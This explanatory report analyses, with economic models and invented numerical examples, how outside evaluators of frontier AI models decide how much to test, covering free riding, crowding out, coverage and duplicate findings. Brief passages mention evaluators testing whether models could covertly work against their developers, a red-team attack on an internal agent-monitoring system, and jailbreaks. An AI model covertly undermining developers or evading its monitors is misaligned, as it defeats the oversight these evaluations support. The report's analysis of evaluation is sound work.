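# How independent evaluators decide how much to test the same frontier AI model

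## Outside evaluators of frontier models and the choices they face

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and test them for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Outside evaluators test them too. In this report, an *evaluator* is any person or organization other than the developer that tests a model, including auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weak points). An evaluator's *probing effort* is the staff time, computing and money it spends looking for flaws or dangerous capabilities in one model.

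Outside testing started informally. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older forum post, quotes the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) as saying it had piloted pre-release tests with OpenAI, Anthropic and others but had no formal access commitments. The arrangements are now much more substantial. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. With this many groups testing the same few models, one group's findings can change what is worth doing for the others.

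### Who the evaluators are and what they gain

Governments run some of the best-known testing bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI was one of two outside groups that had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A government institute wants both a safer model and early knowledge of risks that ministers may have to deal with.

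METR, the obvious example of a nonprofit evaluator, takes no compensation from developers for its evaluation work, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. Its money comes from other sources, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. A finding mainly brings such a group influence over how developers handle risk, along with the reputation that its future funding presumably depends on.

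Commercial firms have entered the field more recently. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) described a partnership in which Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will attack models and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, though Anthropic conceded that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. Such firms hope to earn revenue from testing eventually. It can be hard to distinguish an evaluator from a supplier. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi remarked that Goodfire's assignment, whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, looks a lot like contract work.

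Academics and independent researchers make up the rest. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, gathered experts from universities, security and industry to work out what testing after release requires. In his talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (2025), he pointed out that any user, journalist or hobbyist hacker can report a flaw, and that doctors, lawyers and speakers of less common languages will notice things a company's staff would miss. Anyone who finds a jailbreak (an input that bypasses a model's safeguards) in a released chatbot counts as an evaluator here, even without an institutional affiliation. Academics usually receive credit for their findings. Independent researchers may want credit too, or a bounty if the company offers one.

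Longpre would call AISI a "second party" because it works by arrangement with developers. He uses "third party" only for people further from the company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses "third party" more broadly. Here, "evaluator" covers all of these groups.

An evaluator's motives determine how it reacts when someone else finds a flaw first. A government institute that only wants a safer model loses nothing and can move its staff to other work. An academic who was about to publish the same flaw loses most of the reward. A firm that charges by the day may not care. Real evaluators have mixed motives, so nobody can predict an evaluator's reaction from its legal form alone.

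### Forms of access and what they cost

Charnock and colleagues sort access to the model itself into levels, and the embedded arrangements of late 2026 add a further one:

- **Public access only:** the evaluator waits for release and tests what any customer can use, with filters and usage limits switched on.
- **Black-box access:** the evaluator sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs, without its internals, sometimes using a pre-release version that lacks the usual training to refuse.
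- **Grey-box access:** the evaluator also sees some internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next piece of text, or can fine-tune the model (train it further) on data of its own.
- **White-box access:** the evaluator can read and alter the model's internal states and retrain it towards an objective of the evaluator's choosing.
- **Staff-like access:** an *embedded evaluator* works inside the developer with access close to that of its staff, and can watch training and talk to employees.

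Broader access does not always include everything that narrower access provides. METR's staff-like access at Anthropic, for instance, excludes model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. An embedded evaluator may learn a great deal about a company's conduct but still lack a technical tool that white-box access would provide.

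Deeper access affects which flaws an evaluator can find and how quickly. Charnock and colleagues note that a model has too many possible inputs for anyone to cover by sampling outputs, and that attacks on a model's internals sometimes uncover behaviour that black-box testing misses. They treat information and time as separate parts of access. An evaluator who knows what the training data contained, or what the company's own tests found, can target tests better. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

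*Access cost* is everything an evaluator must pay or risk in order to test. It has several parts:

- **Fees:** the evaluator pays for use of the model and for computing, unless the developer supplies them.
- **Staff:** testing takes scarce specialists away from other projects. Apollo's engagement at OpenAI, by thezvi's account, occupies six people for four months.
- **Waiting:** the evaluator may spend weeks negotiating terms, or may have to wait until release to start.
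- **Legal exposure:** in April 2025 Longpre observed that people who look for ordinary software vulnerabilities often have a safe harbour, a company's promise of legal protection, while people who look for other AI flaws had none. Confidentiality agreements add obligations that last after the test.
- **Security conditions:** OpenAI lists a secure on-site environment, conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols. Evaluators also have to protect themselves. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

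"Cheaper access" could mean a fall in any of these, and the effects may differ. Free tokens reduce the cost of each further test, so they mostly encourage groups that are already testing to do more. A safe harbour makes it less risky to start, so its main effect may be to bring in new evaluators. Providing access also takes the developer's staff time and risks leaking its secrets, and the developer may pass some of that burden on to evaluators by offering shorter visits or setting stricter conditions.

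### Probing, searching and disclosing

Every evaluator chooses how much to probe, where to look and what to disclose. The amount of effort varies widely. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Apollo had six people working over four months, or about 24 person-months, which is more than thirty times as much labour. But a developer that grants a week of access largely decides how much testing the evaluator can do. Evaluators can choose their level of effort much more freely when they test a public model than when they test one before release.

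Evaluators decide where to look partly by choosing a method. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessments that check the developer's own tests from those that apply independent methods and those that supply expertise the developer lacks. Re-running a developer's test will often produce a *duplicate*, a finding that someone else has already made or makes independently. Replication can still be worth the money, since the Forum reports that it turns up errors in the original test, but it is less useful for finding flaws that nobody was looking for.

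Buck, who writes on the forum LessWrong and works at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, instead distinguishes evaluators that generate facts from those that analyse evidence the company has already produced. Measuring whether a model can help with a cyberattack is an example of the first job. METR did the second when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Buck doubts that the two jobs belong in the same organisation, because the skills differ so much.

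Evaluators also differ in what they test. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, METR will study the company's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward), and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. A developer can spread the evaluators it invites across different subjects, but nobody does this for the outsiders who test a public chatbot. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with one to three weeks can often identify only the obvious vulnerabilities. Short evaluations therefore probably increase overlap, because several groups are likely to find the same obvious ones.

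Evaluators also have to decide whether to disclose what they find. Longpre said that people who find an AI flaw tend to do one of three things: keep quiet because they have nowhere to send it, email a single company, or post it on social media to avoid being scooped. Each option has drawbacks. *Disclosure cost* is what an evaluator loses or risks by reporting a finding, such as a damaged relationship with the developer. *Concealment cost* is what it loses or risks by withholding one, such as lost credit or blame for later harm.

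A reader of Buck's post compared evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and, according to the reader, stayed quiet because the client was too valuable to lose. Buck found the tension "pretty concerning" but replied that Redwood depends little on official relationships with developers. An organisation that needs access before release for all its work is in a weaker position to speak out.

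Evaluators must also decide how to report on what a developer would not show them. A low score for secrecy gives the company a reason to disclose more, but it makes the score a worse estimate of risk. Buck gives the example of AI Lab Watch, which rated developers' safety practices. It initially marked Google down on security because Google had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result.

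### Coverage and public coverage

*Coverage* is the share of a model's serious flaws that at least one evaluator has found. Suppose a model has F serious flaws, evaluator j finds flaw i with probability pᵢⱼ, and the evaluators' successes are independent of one another. Expected coverage is then

C = 1 − (1/F) Σᵢ Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)

The product Πⱼ is the chance that every evaluator misses flaw i. Averaging it over all the flaws gives the expected share that nobody finds, and coverage is one minus that share.

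If two evaluators each find half the flaws and their successes are independent, expected coverage is 75%. If both find the same half, it is 50%, and if they find opposite halves, it is 100%. Total effort could be identical in all three cases, so you can't tell much about coverage from the number of hours or evaluators without some idea of how much the searches overlap. Nobody knows F for a real model, so coverage is useful for reasoning but can only be measured indirectly.

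*Public coverage* is the share of serious flaws that someone has found and disclosed to those who must act on them, so it can never exceed coverage. If only the developer can repair a flaw, such as a faulty internal monitor, a private report to the developer is enough. But if a jailbreak works on several companies' models, all of those companies need to know.

Redaction can widen the gap. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A government that needs only the conclusions can still act on them, but another evaluator has much less evidence with which to check METR's reasoning or build on its work.

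### Why cheaper access could raise or lower coverage

In economics, efforts are *strategic substitutes* if, when one party does more, the others want to do less. For example, two groups of evaluators might plan to ask a model the same biology questions. If the first group does so thoroughly, the second can expect mostly duplicate results and has less reason to run the test.

Efforts are *strategic complements* if, when one evaluator does more, the others want to do more. For example, if one evaluator finds a reliable way past a model's refusals, a second evaluator can measure the dangerous knowledge behind them. Testing that had seemed pointless is then worth doing.

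Let Uⱼ be what evaluator j gains, net of costs, when it spends effort eⱼ and another evaluator spends eₖ. The derivative ∂²Uⱼ/∂eⱼ∂eₖ measures how the other evaluator's effort changes the value to j of a little more effort of its own. The efforts are substitutes for j where this derivative is negative and complements where it is positive. The same two evaluators' efforts can be substitutes on one kind of flaw and complements on another.

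When access becomes cheaper, each evaluator can do more testing, which raises coverage. But each can also expect others to test more, and if efforts are substitutes, that expectation is a reason to test less. *Crowding out* is the fall in some evaluators' effort caused by others' effort or information.

An example with invented numbers shows that the second effect need not be small. The two independent evaluators above each find half the flaws, for coverage of 75%. Cheaper access brings in a third, who finds 30%. If the first two test as much as before, coverage rises to 82.5%. If they test less and each finds only 40%, the chance that all three miss a given flaw is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 25.2%, so coverage is 74.8%, slightly lower than before the third evaluator joined. With complements, the third evaluator's arrival would have led the first two to test more, and coverage would have risen above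 82.5%.

Which of these happens depends on what evaluators gain from a finding, how far their searches overlap, and what they learn of each other's results. Most of the theory on these questions comes from other settings, such as voluntary contributions to shared goods, the sharing of research findings, and paid searches for software bugs. There appears to be no published formal model of frontier-AI evaluators, so applying a result from another setting to them is an inference, and it holds only as far as that setting's assumptions fit them.

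## How much each evaluator probes when all benefit from the findings

When an evaluator finds a flaw and the developer repairs it, the repair benefits everyone who wanted it, including evaluators that did none of the work. Economists call this a *public good* because one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others, and nobody can exclude others from it. Street lighting is another example.

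*Free riding* means enjoying a public good without helping to provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions that can lead to it: each member's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, each member loses more by contributing than it gains from its own contribution, and one member's decision has little effect on what the others do. Only a handful of evaluators are well equipped to test frontier AI, so one group's decision to test could easily change what the others do. How much they free ride then depends on how each group reacts to the rest.

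To isolate those reactions, we assume that every finding reaches everyone who cares about it and that nobody gains anything extra by making it themselves. Bounties and academic credit break the second assumption because they reward whoever is first.

### What the theory of public goods predicts

*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) sets out the standard model. Each person divides their wealth between private spending and a contribution to the public good, and cares about the total that everyone contributes. The model has exactly one *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. Moving a little wealth from one contributor to another leaves the total unchanged, but moving a lot changes both who contributes and the total.

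For example, suppose two evaluators each have a budget of 8, and each one's satisfaction is its spending on other things multiplied by the total that both spend on testing. In equilibrium each spends 2.67 on testing, for a total of 5.33. If a funder moves 1 from one budget to the other, the richer evaluator spends 1 more on testing and the poorer one spends 1 less, so the total is still 5.33. If the funder moves 4 instead, the poorer evaluator stops testing and the richer one spends 6. The efficient total would be 8 in every case.

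Outside funding raises total spending on testing, but by less than the amount given. A grant of 2 to one of the original evaluators leads it to spend 1.33 more on testing while the other spends 0.67 less, so the total rises by only 0.67. Free model credits have the same effect if they replace money the evaluator would have spent on testing anyway. A lower price for each further test works differently because it also changes what the evaluator gives up by testing more.

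Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared the usual sum of contributions with a weakest-link rule, where the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets, and a best-shot rule, where the largest does. The weakest-link rule applies to a sea wall, which protects only as well as its lowest stretch. The best-shot rule tends to apply when there is one overwhelmingly important prize and anyone's effort might secure it for everyone. Hirshleifer found that the shortfall in provision is worse under the best-shot rule than under the sum.

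Only one evaluator needs to find a flaw for all to benefit, but whether extra searches help depends on how they overlap. If the deepest search finds everything that shallower ones would, only the deepest matters, and finding flaws is a best-shot problem. If each search has an independent chance of success, a second search still helps, and total effort matters.

The same issue arises in computer security, where a system's reliability can depend on several people's work. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives each agent i a value vᵢ from a working system and a constant cost cᵢ for each unit of effort. When reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort, only the agent with the highest ratio vᵢ/cᵢ works. That agent stops when another unit is no longer worth the cost, and by then it isn't worth the cost to anyone else either. Total effort is too low, because the agent ignores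 what its work is worth to the others.

The evaluator with higher costs may also end up doing all the work. Suppose a government institute values a working system at 1 and pays 0.2 per unit of effort, while a university group values it at 0.3 and pays 0.1. The institute's ratio of value to cost is 5 and the university's is 3, so the institute does all the work, at twice what the university would have paid for the same effort.

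*Public goods in networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2007) studies goods that benefit only the contributor and people directly linked to them, rather than everyone. Every network has an equilibrium in which some people contribute and others free ride. A new link gives people access to more of the good but weakens their incentive to contribute, so adding one can leave society worse off.

For instance, suppose evaluator B shares results with both A and C, but A and C don't share with each other. Each wants to see the results of ten days' testing and doesn't care who does it. In one equilibrium, A and C each test for ten days and B does nothing, for a total of twenty days. If A and C then start sharing, ten days are enough for all three, and the total falls by half. In another equilibrium, B does all ten days from the start, and sharing between A and C doesn't change the total.

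Sharing also reduces what an evaluator would pay for access. *Information Sale on Network* (Do, Han and Li, 2024), a preliminary paper on data sales, derives the most a buyer would pay when its contacts may already have the data. If the buyer starts with information of precision 1 and the data would add another 1, it will pay up to 0.5 if none of its contacts has bought, 0.17 if one has and 0.08 if two have. If the buyers know little to begin with and all share with one another, the seller earns most by selling to just one. Developers don't necessarily set access terms to maximise such profits, but an evaluator that expects to see other groups' results might value its own access in much the same way.

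### Two evaluators looking for the same flaw

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. Evaluators A and B look for the same flaw, and their successes are independent. A finds it with probability q_A and B with probability q_B. Each values its discovery by anyone at 1. An evaluator's search costs (k/2)q², where k stands for how expensive its access is. A's payoff is therefore

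U_A = 1 − (1 − q_A)(1 − q_B) − (k_A/2)q_A²

A little more probing by A is useful only if B misses the flaw, which has probability 1 − q_B. It costs A an extra k_A q_A for each unit of added probability. A stops where the benefit equals the cost:

q_A = (1 − q_B)/k_A, or 1 if that is smaller

B chooses by the same rule, with A and B swapped. The more B probes, the less A wants to probe, so their efforts are strategic substitutes.

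With k = 2 for both, each finds the flaw with probability 1/3. The chance that both miss it is 4/9, so coverage is 55.6%. (If every flaw in the model is like this one, the probability of finding it is also the expected share of flaws found.) If A and B instead agreed to search equally hard, at the level best for the two together, each would choose a probability of 1/2 and coverage would be 75%. Without an agreement they search less, because neither counts the other's benefit. With these costs, any split in which the two probabilities add to 1 has the same joint payoff as the equal one, even if A finds the flaw for certain and B does nothing.

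Now suppose A's access becomes cheaper and k_A falls to 1.5. A raises its probability from 1/3 to 1/2, B cuts back from 1/3 to 1/4, and coverage rises to 62.5%. If B had stayed at 1/3, coverage would have reached 66.7%, so crowding out eliminates more than a third of the possible gain.

If B gets the same discount, both choose a probability of 0.4 and coverage is 64%, only 1.5 percentage points more than when A alone had it. In general, two equal evaluators each choose a probability of 1/(1 + k), which rises as k falls, so an equal cost cut for both always raises coverage. Each has a reason to search less because the other is searching more, but its own lower cost has a larger effect.

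### When a newcomer lowers coverage

The result can be quite different if one evaluator is already finding most of the flaws. Suppose a strong evaluator has k = 1.2 and nobody else has access. It finds 83.3% of the flaws. The developer then admits a newcomer, who cares about the flaws just as much. The outcome depends on the newcomer's costs:

| Newcomer's k | Strong evaluator finds | Newcomer finds | Coverage |
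|---|---|---|---|
| No access | 83.3% | – | 83.3% |
| 5/3 | 66.7% | 20% | 73.3% |
| 1.25 | 50% | 40% | 70% |
| 25/24 | 16.7% | 80% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

When the newcomer's k is 5/3, its arrival lowers coverage by ten percentage points. The strong evaluator goes from missing one flaw in six to missing one in three, and the newcomer catches only a fifth of those misses. Lowering the newcomer's access costs reduces coverage further until its k falls to 1.25. Below that, coverage recovers, but it returns to its original level only when the newcomer's costs are well below the strong evaluator's.

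To see why coverage falls and then rises, write q_S for the strong evaluator's probability and q_N for the newcomer's. The strong evaluator stops where 1.2q_S = 1 − q_N. The chance that both miss a flaw is then

(1 − q_S)(1 − q_N) = 1.2 × q_S(1 − q_S)

The product q_S(1 − q_S) is largest when q_S is 50%, so more flaws escape both searches as the strong evaluator lowers q_S from 83.3% towards 50%. Below 50%, fewer escape because the newcomer takes over the testing at lower cost.

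In this model, then, making access cheaper for one evaluator raises coverage if the other is finding less than half the flaws and lowers it if the other is finding more than half. A's discount in the earlier example raised coverage because B was finding only a third. When k is above 1 for both evaluators, they can't both be finding more than half, so a developer could avoid lowering coverage by giving the discount to whichever is already finding more.

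Adding equally capable evaluators can also lower the combined result. One evaluator with k = 1.2 reaches 83.3% alone, but two such evaluators reach only 70.2% together. It takes ten to exceed the figure for one, and they reach 83.5%.

The strong evaluator has no reason to object to the newcomer. At k = 5/3 its payoff rises from 0.42 to 0.47, because it saves more on searching than it loses from lower coverage. The newcomer gets 0.70, but it would have had 0.83 if it had tested nothing and used the strong evaluator's findings. The newcomer would therefore do better if it could convince the strong evaluator that it would never test. People who use the model but don't test it lose from the fall in coverage.

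*Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) reaches a similar result for joint audits, in which two accounting firms separately examine the same company and sign one report. In their model, two big firms together produce evidence exactly as precise as one big firm would alone, but a big firm and a small one produce less precise evidence because of free riding. They assume that the big firm can improve its evidence at lower cost and bears a larger share of the losses from a mistake, such as lawsuits and damage to reputation.

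France has required joint audits for public companies since 1966, while Denmark abolished its requirement in 2005, after 75 years. Deng and colleagues describe the evidence on audit quality as mixed. Their result is a reason to be cautious about adding a weaker evaluator, but it may not apply directly to AI evaluators, who usually publish separate reports and don't share responsibility for one opinion.

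### Why the shape of the costs matters

Varian's assumption of constant costs rules out this kind of fall. Suppose that the evaluators' total effort X finds a flaw with probability 1 − e^(−X), that each unit of effort costs c, and that discovery is worth v to each evaluator. This formula still describes independent searches. If A misses the flaw with probability e^(−x_A) and B misses it with probability e^(−x_B), where x_A and x_B are their efforts, then both miss it with probability e^(−(x_A + x_B)).

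An evaluator continues as long as v × e^(−X) is greater than c, so the search ends when the chance that nobody has found the flaw is c/v. Coverage is

C = 1 − c/v

provided that c is less than v. The number of evaluators doesn't appear in the formula. With v = 1 and c = 0.2, one evaluator reaches 80%, and so do fifty. Varian proved the general version: adding identical agents leaves total effort unchanged while the best total for the group rises. In this example the best coverage would be 90% for two evaluators and 96% for five.

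If evaluators value discovery equally but have different costs, the one with the lowest cost does all the probing. Cheaper access for one evaluator therefore either raises coverage or leaves it unchanged. For example, suppose the lowest cost is 0.2 and a rival's is 0.5. Cutting the rival's cost to 0.25 changes nothing, but cutting it to 0.15 makes the rival take over the probing and raises coverage from 80% to 85%.

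The two models differ because each halving of the chance of missing a flaw costs the same under constant costs but not under quadratic costs. In the quadratic model with k = 1.2, raising the chance of finding the flaw from 0% to 50% costs 0.15, and going from 50% to 75% costs 0.19. The next halving, to 87.5%, costs only 0.12, and the one after that costs 0.07. So when the strong evaluator cuts back from 83.3%, it gives up testing that cost little for how much it reduced the chance of missing a flaw.

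More generally, an evaluator searches until the cost of slightly more effort equals the chance that everyone would otherwise miss the flaw (taking the value of discovery as 1). If an established evaluator cuts back in response to a newcomer and its next unit of effort then costs more, it will accept a higher chance that everyone misses the flaw, and coverage falls. If that unit costs less, coverage rises. A newcomer therefore lowers coverage when the established evaluator has *economies of scale*, meaning that each additional unit of search costs less than the one before.

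Real evaluators probably have such economies at first. They have to negotiate access, build test tools and learn how the model behaves before they can find much, and after that each further test takes little extra work. But the last flaws are presumably the hardest to find, which raises the cost of finding each one. The quadratic formula leaves out this difficulty, since it lets an evaluator find every flaw at a cost of k/2. The fall to 70% therefore shows that cheaper access can lower coverage, but not how often it does.

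### Thorough and shallow testing

Economies of scale are strongest when an evaluator must run its whole test or none of it. Suppose two evaluators face this choice. The thorough one finds 90% of the flaws for a fixed cost of 0.5, and the shallow one finds 50%. As before, each values discovery at 1 and finds flaws independently of the other.

Working alone, the thorough evaluator gains 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the shallow evaluator is also testing, the thorough test adds only half of 0.9, or 0.45, because the shallow test would have found the other half anyway. This is less than the cost of 0.5, so the thorough evaluator withdraws. The shallow test, in turn, adds 0.5 if nobody else tests but only 0.05 if the thorough evaluator does. What happens depends on the cost of the shallow test:

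- **Above 0.5:** the shallow evaluator never tests, the thorough one does, and coverage is 90%.
- **Between 0.05 and 0.5:** either evaluator may test while the other stays out, so coverage can be 90% or 50%.
- **Below 0.05:** the shallow evaluator tests whatever happens, the thorough one withdraws, and coverage is 50%.

In the middle range, which evaluator tests the model depends on what everyone expects. The shallow evaluator has no reason to start if everyone expects the thorough one to do its usual work, but the thorough one doesn't test if everyone expects a quick test instead. Once the shallow test costs less than 0.05, the better outcome, in which the thorough evaluator tests, is no longer an equilibrium.

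Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, found that best-shot games also have several possible equilibria. Several people may each be willing to provide the good, but only one does in each equilibrium. They also studied "better-shot" games, where larger contributions count disproportionately but smaller ones still count. When this effect is strong enough, and under the preferences they assumed, dropping some contributors from an equilibrium gives another equilibrium with more of the good.

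In their numerical example, two people each have an income of 8, and each person's payoff is private spending times the largest contribution. One person contributes 4, which gives the contributor a payoff of 16 and the free rider 32. If the contributor instead gives that 4 to the other person, only the recipient is willing to contribute, and contributes 6. The giver's payoff rises to 24 and the recipient's to 36. Similarly, a shallow evaluator might do more good by helping to fund a thorough one than by running its own test.

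Lowering the thorough evaluator's cost below 0.45 also works, because it then tests even if the shallow one does. If the shallow test costs less than 0.05, both test and coverage is 95%. A developer does the opposite when it offers many groups a cheap week of access but leaves months of deeper work expensive. This is a real concern because Charnock and colleagues observed that short evaluations often identify only the obvious vulnerabilities, but they didn't measure whether short evaluations cause anyone else to withdraw.

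### How the assumptions affect the result

The strong evaluator above cut back because it knew about the newcomer. Otherwise, it would have kept finding 83.3% of the flaws. A newcomer with k = 5/3 that knew this would have searched just enough to find 10%, and coverage would have *risen* to 85%. Crowding out depends on what evaluators expect of one another, so publicly announcing a new testing partner could lead others to test less before the partner runs any tests.

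Uncertainty about the amount of testing makes less difference in this model because an evaluator's best choice depends only on the other's average probability of success. It reacts to a 50% chance of a thorough search much as it would to a search that is sure to happen but half as likely to succeed. Uncertainty can matter more in other models. Barbieri and Malueg extended the standard public-good model to people with private information, and found that crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one-for-one.

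Coverage can also fall when evaluators move in sequence. Suppose A and B both have k = 2, but A moves first and B can see how much A has done. A's best choice is to do nothing, and B then searches to 50%, so coverage is 50% instead of the 55.6% they reach when they move at the same time. Varian found that when efforts add up and costs are constant, moving in sequence never produces more reliability than moving at the same time, and sometimes produces less. If evaluators with costs of 0.2 and 0.25 choose at the same time, only the lower-cost one works, and coverage is 80%. If the lower-cost one goes first, it can leave the work to the other, and coverage is 75%.

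Varian therefore recommended that the agent with the lower benefit-cost ratio move first. For AI evaluation, this would mean giving early access to the group with less reason to test and leaving most of the testing until later. The advice looks poor if "later" means after release, because Varian's model doesn't account for harm from delay, and a flaw may harm customers before anyone finds it.

Independent detection is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that whoever searches harder finds everything the other would have found, which is the exact best-shot case. The strong evaluator (k = 1.2) and the newcomer (k = 5/3) then have two possible equilibria: the strong evaluator works alone and finds 83.3%, or the newcomer works alone and finds 60%. Admitting the newcomer might do no harm, but it might also replace a good search with a worse one. If the evaluators instead look for entirely different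 flaws, neither has a reason to test less when the other tests, and the newcomer's findings add to coverage.

Assuming that all evaluators value discovery equally is partly a choice of units, because an evaluator that values discovery twice as much behaves like one whose k is half as large. Valuing discovery more has the same effect on probing as easier access. It matters more whether evaluators value other people's discoveries as much as their own, and many probably don't. METR gains influence from its own reports, and a firm like Faculty can hardly advertise a flaw that somebody else found.

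Economists ran into this problem with charity. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that if donors care only about the total, the fraction of people who give shrinks to zero as the population grows. That isn't what happens, so he concluded that the model must include other motives for giving. Bernheim (1986) likewise found that this assumption about donors has "untenable implications". The same criticism applies to models that assume evaluators don't care who finds a flaw.

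To include a private motive, let an evaluator value its own discovery at 1 and a discovery made only by someone else at s, where s is between 0 and 1. A's best choice becomes

q_A = (1 − s × q_B)/k_A, or 1 if that is smaller

With k = 2 for both, coverage is 55.6% at s = 1, 64% at s = 0.5 and 75% at s = 0. Evaluators do more themselves when they benefit less from each other's work. Similarly, Bloch and Zenginobuz found in *The Effect of Spillovers on the Provision of Local Public Goods* that larger spillovers between neighbouring governments reduce the total they provide when benefits spill over equally in both directions. Smaller governments always cut back, though larger ones may do more.

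A private motive can also make a newcomer raise coverage instead of lowering it. With the same strong evaluator (k = 1.2) and newcomer (k = 5/3), the newcomer's arrival cut coverage from 83.3% to 73.3% when s was 1. At s = 0.5 coverage falls only to 80%, and at s = 0.25 it rises to 86.3%. Evaluators who mostly want findings of their own will therefore tend to keep testing when others join, even if they would be glad if someone else found the flaw.

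## Duplicate findings and findings that matter only together

In the examples so far, all flaws were equally hard to find. In practice, some turn up on the first afternoon of testing, while others appear only in response to an unusual input that few people would think to try. Evaluators with similar skills tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

### Why similar evaluators find the same flaws

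As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model has 20 serious flaws. Ten are easy, and each evaluator finds each of them with probability 0.5. Ten are hard, and the probability is only 0.05. The evaluators work independently and never cut back because of one another, so free riding plays no part. On average, they find:

| Evaluators | Findings in total | Easy flaws found | Hard flaws found | Distinct flaws |
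|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 11 | 7.5 | 1 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 27.5 | 9.7 | 2.3 | 12 |
| 10 | 55 | 10 | 4 | 14 |

More than half of the five evaluators' findings are duplicates. The fifth evaluator does as much work as the first but adds only 0.7 new flaws.

For two evaluators, the effect of uneven difficulty has a simple formula. Let p̄_A and p̄_B be the average probabilities with which A and B find a flaw. Expected coverage is

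C = 1 − (1 − p̄_A)(1 − p̄_B) − Cov(p_A, p_B)

The covariance across flaws is positive when the flaws that are easy for A to find are also easy for B. Both evaluators' average probability of finding a flaw is 0.275, and the covariance is about 0.05, which gives coverage of 42%, or 8.5 flaws. If all 20 flaws had a probability of 0.275, the same two evaluators would find 9.5.

Shared tools and training increase the overlap. Suppose B runs the same test as A for a random half of the flaws and gets the same result. B still finds 5.5 flaws, but the two groups together now find only 7 distinct ones. This could easily happen if both groups use the same public test sets or learned their attacks from the same papers.

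Dividing the flaws between A and B keeps them from repeating each other's tests. If each searches its own half twice as thoroughly, the total returns to 8.5, but it goes no higher because each flaw still gets two independent chances to be found. The total can exceed 8.5 only if the division also makes each evaluator better at finding the flaws in its half.

How much better depends on how many evaluators there are. If the second evaluator ignores the easy flaws, it must have at least a 31% chance of finding each hard one to add as much as it would by searching for everything. The fifth evaluator needs only a 9% chance, because the first four have already found nearly all the easy flaws. A developer with two outside evaluators may therefore do well to let both search broadly, while one with five has more reason to have some search only for hard flaws.

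Evaluators who use different methods can find more flaws together, even when none of them is better overall. Suppose B's method works well on the flaws that A finds hard, so that B's probabilities of finding each flaw are the reverse of A's. Each finds 5.5 flaws on average, but together they find 10.5, which is more than three evaluators like A would find.

A duplicate report also suggests that a flaw is easy to find. In the original example, 99% of the flaws that two evaluators both find are easy ones. Attackers will presumably find those flaws easily too, so a duplicate report is a reason to repair a flaw quickly. When five evaluators search, most of the flaws that only one finds are hard.

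### Estimating how many flaws remain

The amount of overlap can also help estimate how many flaws nobody has found. Biologists use a similar method, called *capture-recapture*, to count wild animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If few do, the lake probably holds many fish.

Suppose one evaluator finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m flaws are on both lists. If the searches are independent and all flaws are equally easy to find, the second evaluator should find about the same share of the first one's flaws as of all flaws. That means m/n₁ is about n₂/N, where N is the unknown total. The estimate is therefore

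N = n₁ × n₂ / m

For example, if one evaluator finds 40 flaws and another finds 30, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together they have found 58 distinct flaws, so about 42 remain unfound.

The method does much worse on the 20-flaw example. On average, two evaluators find 5.5 flaws each, with 2.5 in common, so the estimated total is about 12. By that estimate they have missed three or four flaws, but they have actually missed more than eleven. The estimate is too low because the overlap consists almost entirely of easy flaws. Two evaluators can therefore have a large overlap even when they have missed most of the hard flaws.

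If B copies half of A's tests, the average overlap rises to 4 and the estimate falls to 7.5. Having found 7 distinct flaws, the evaluators would think they had almost finished, although 13 flaws remain. If B's method is the reverse of A's, the average overlap falls to half a flaw and the estimate rises to about 60. A developer that gives evaluators different assignments will therefore get more coverage but can't use this formula to measure it.

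Software engineers have tried capture-recapture on *inspections*, in which several people independently read a document or program and list its defects. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues reviewed this work in *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. They wrote that the method was introduced to inspections in 1992, that most of the research had evaluated it, and that more experience of applying it was needed.

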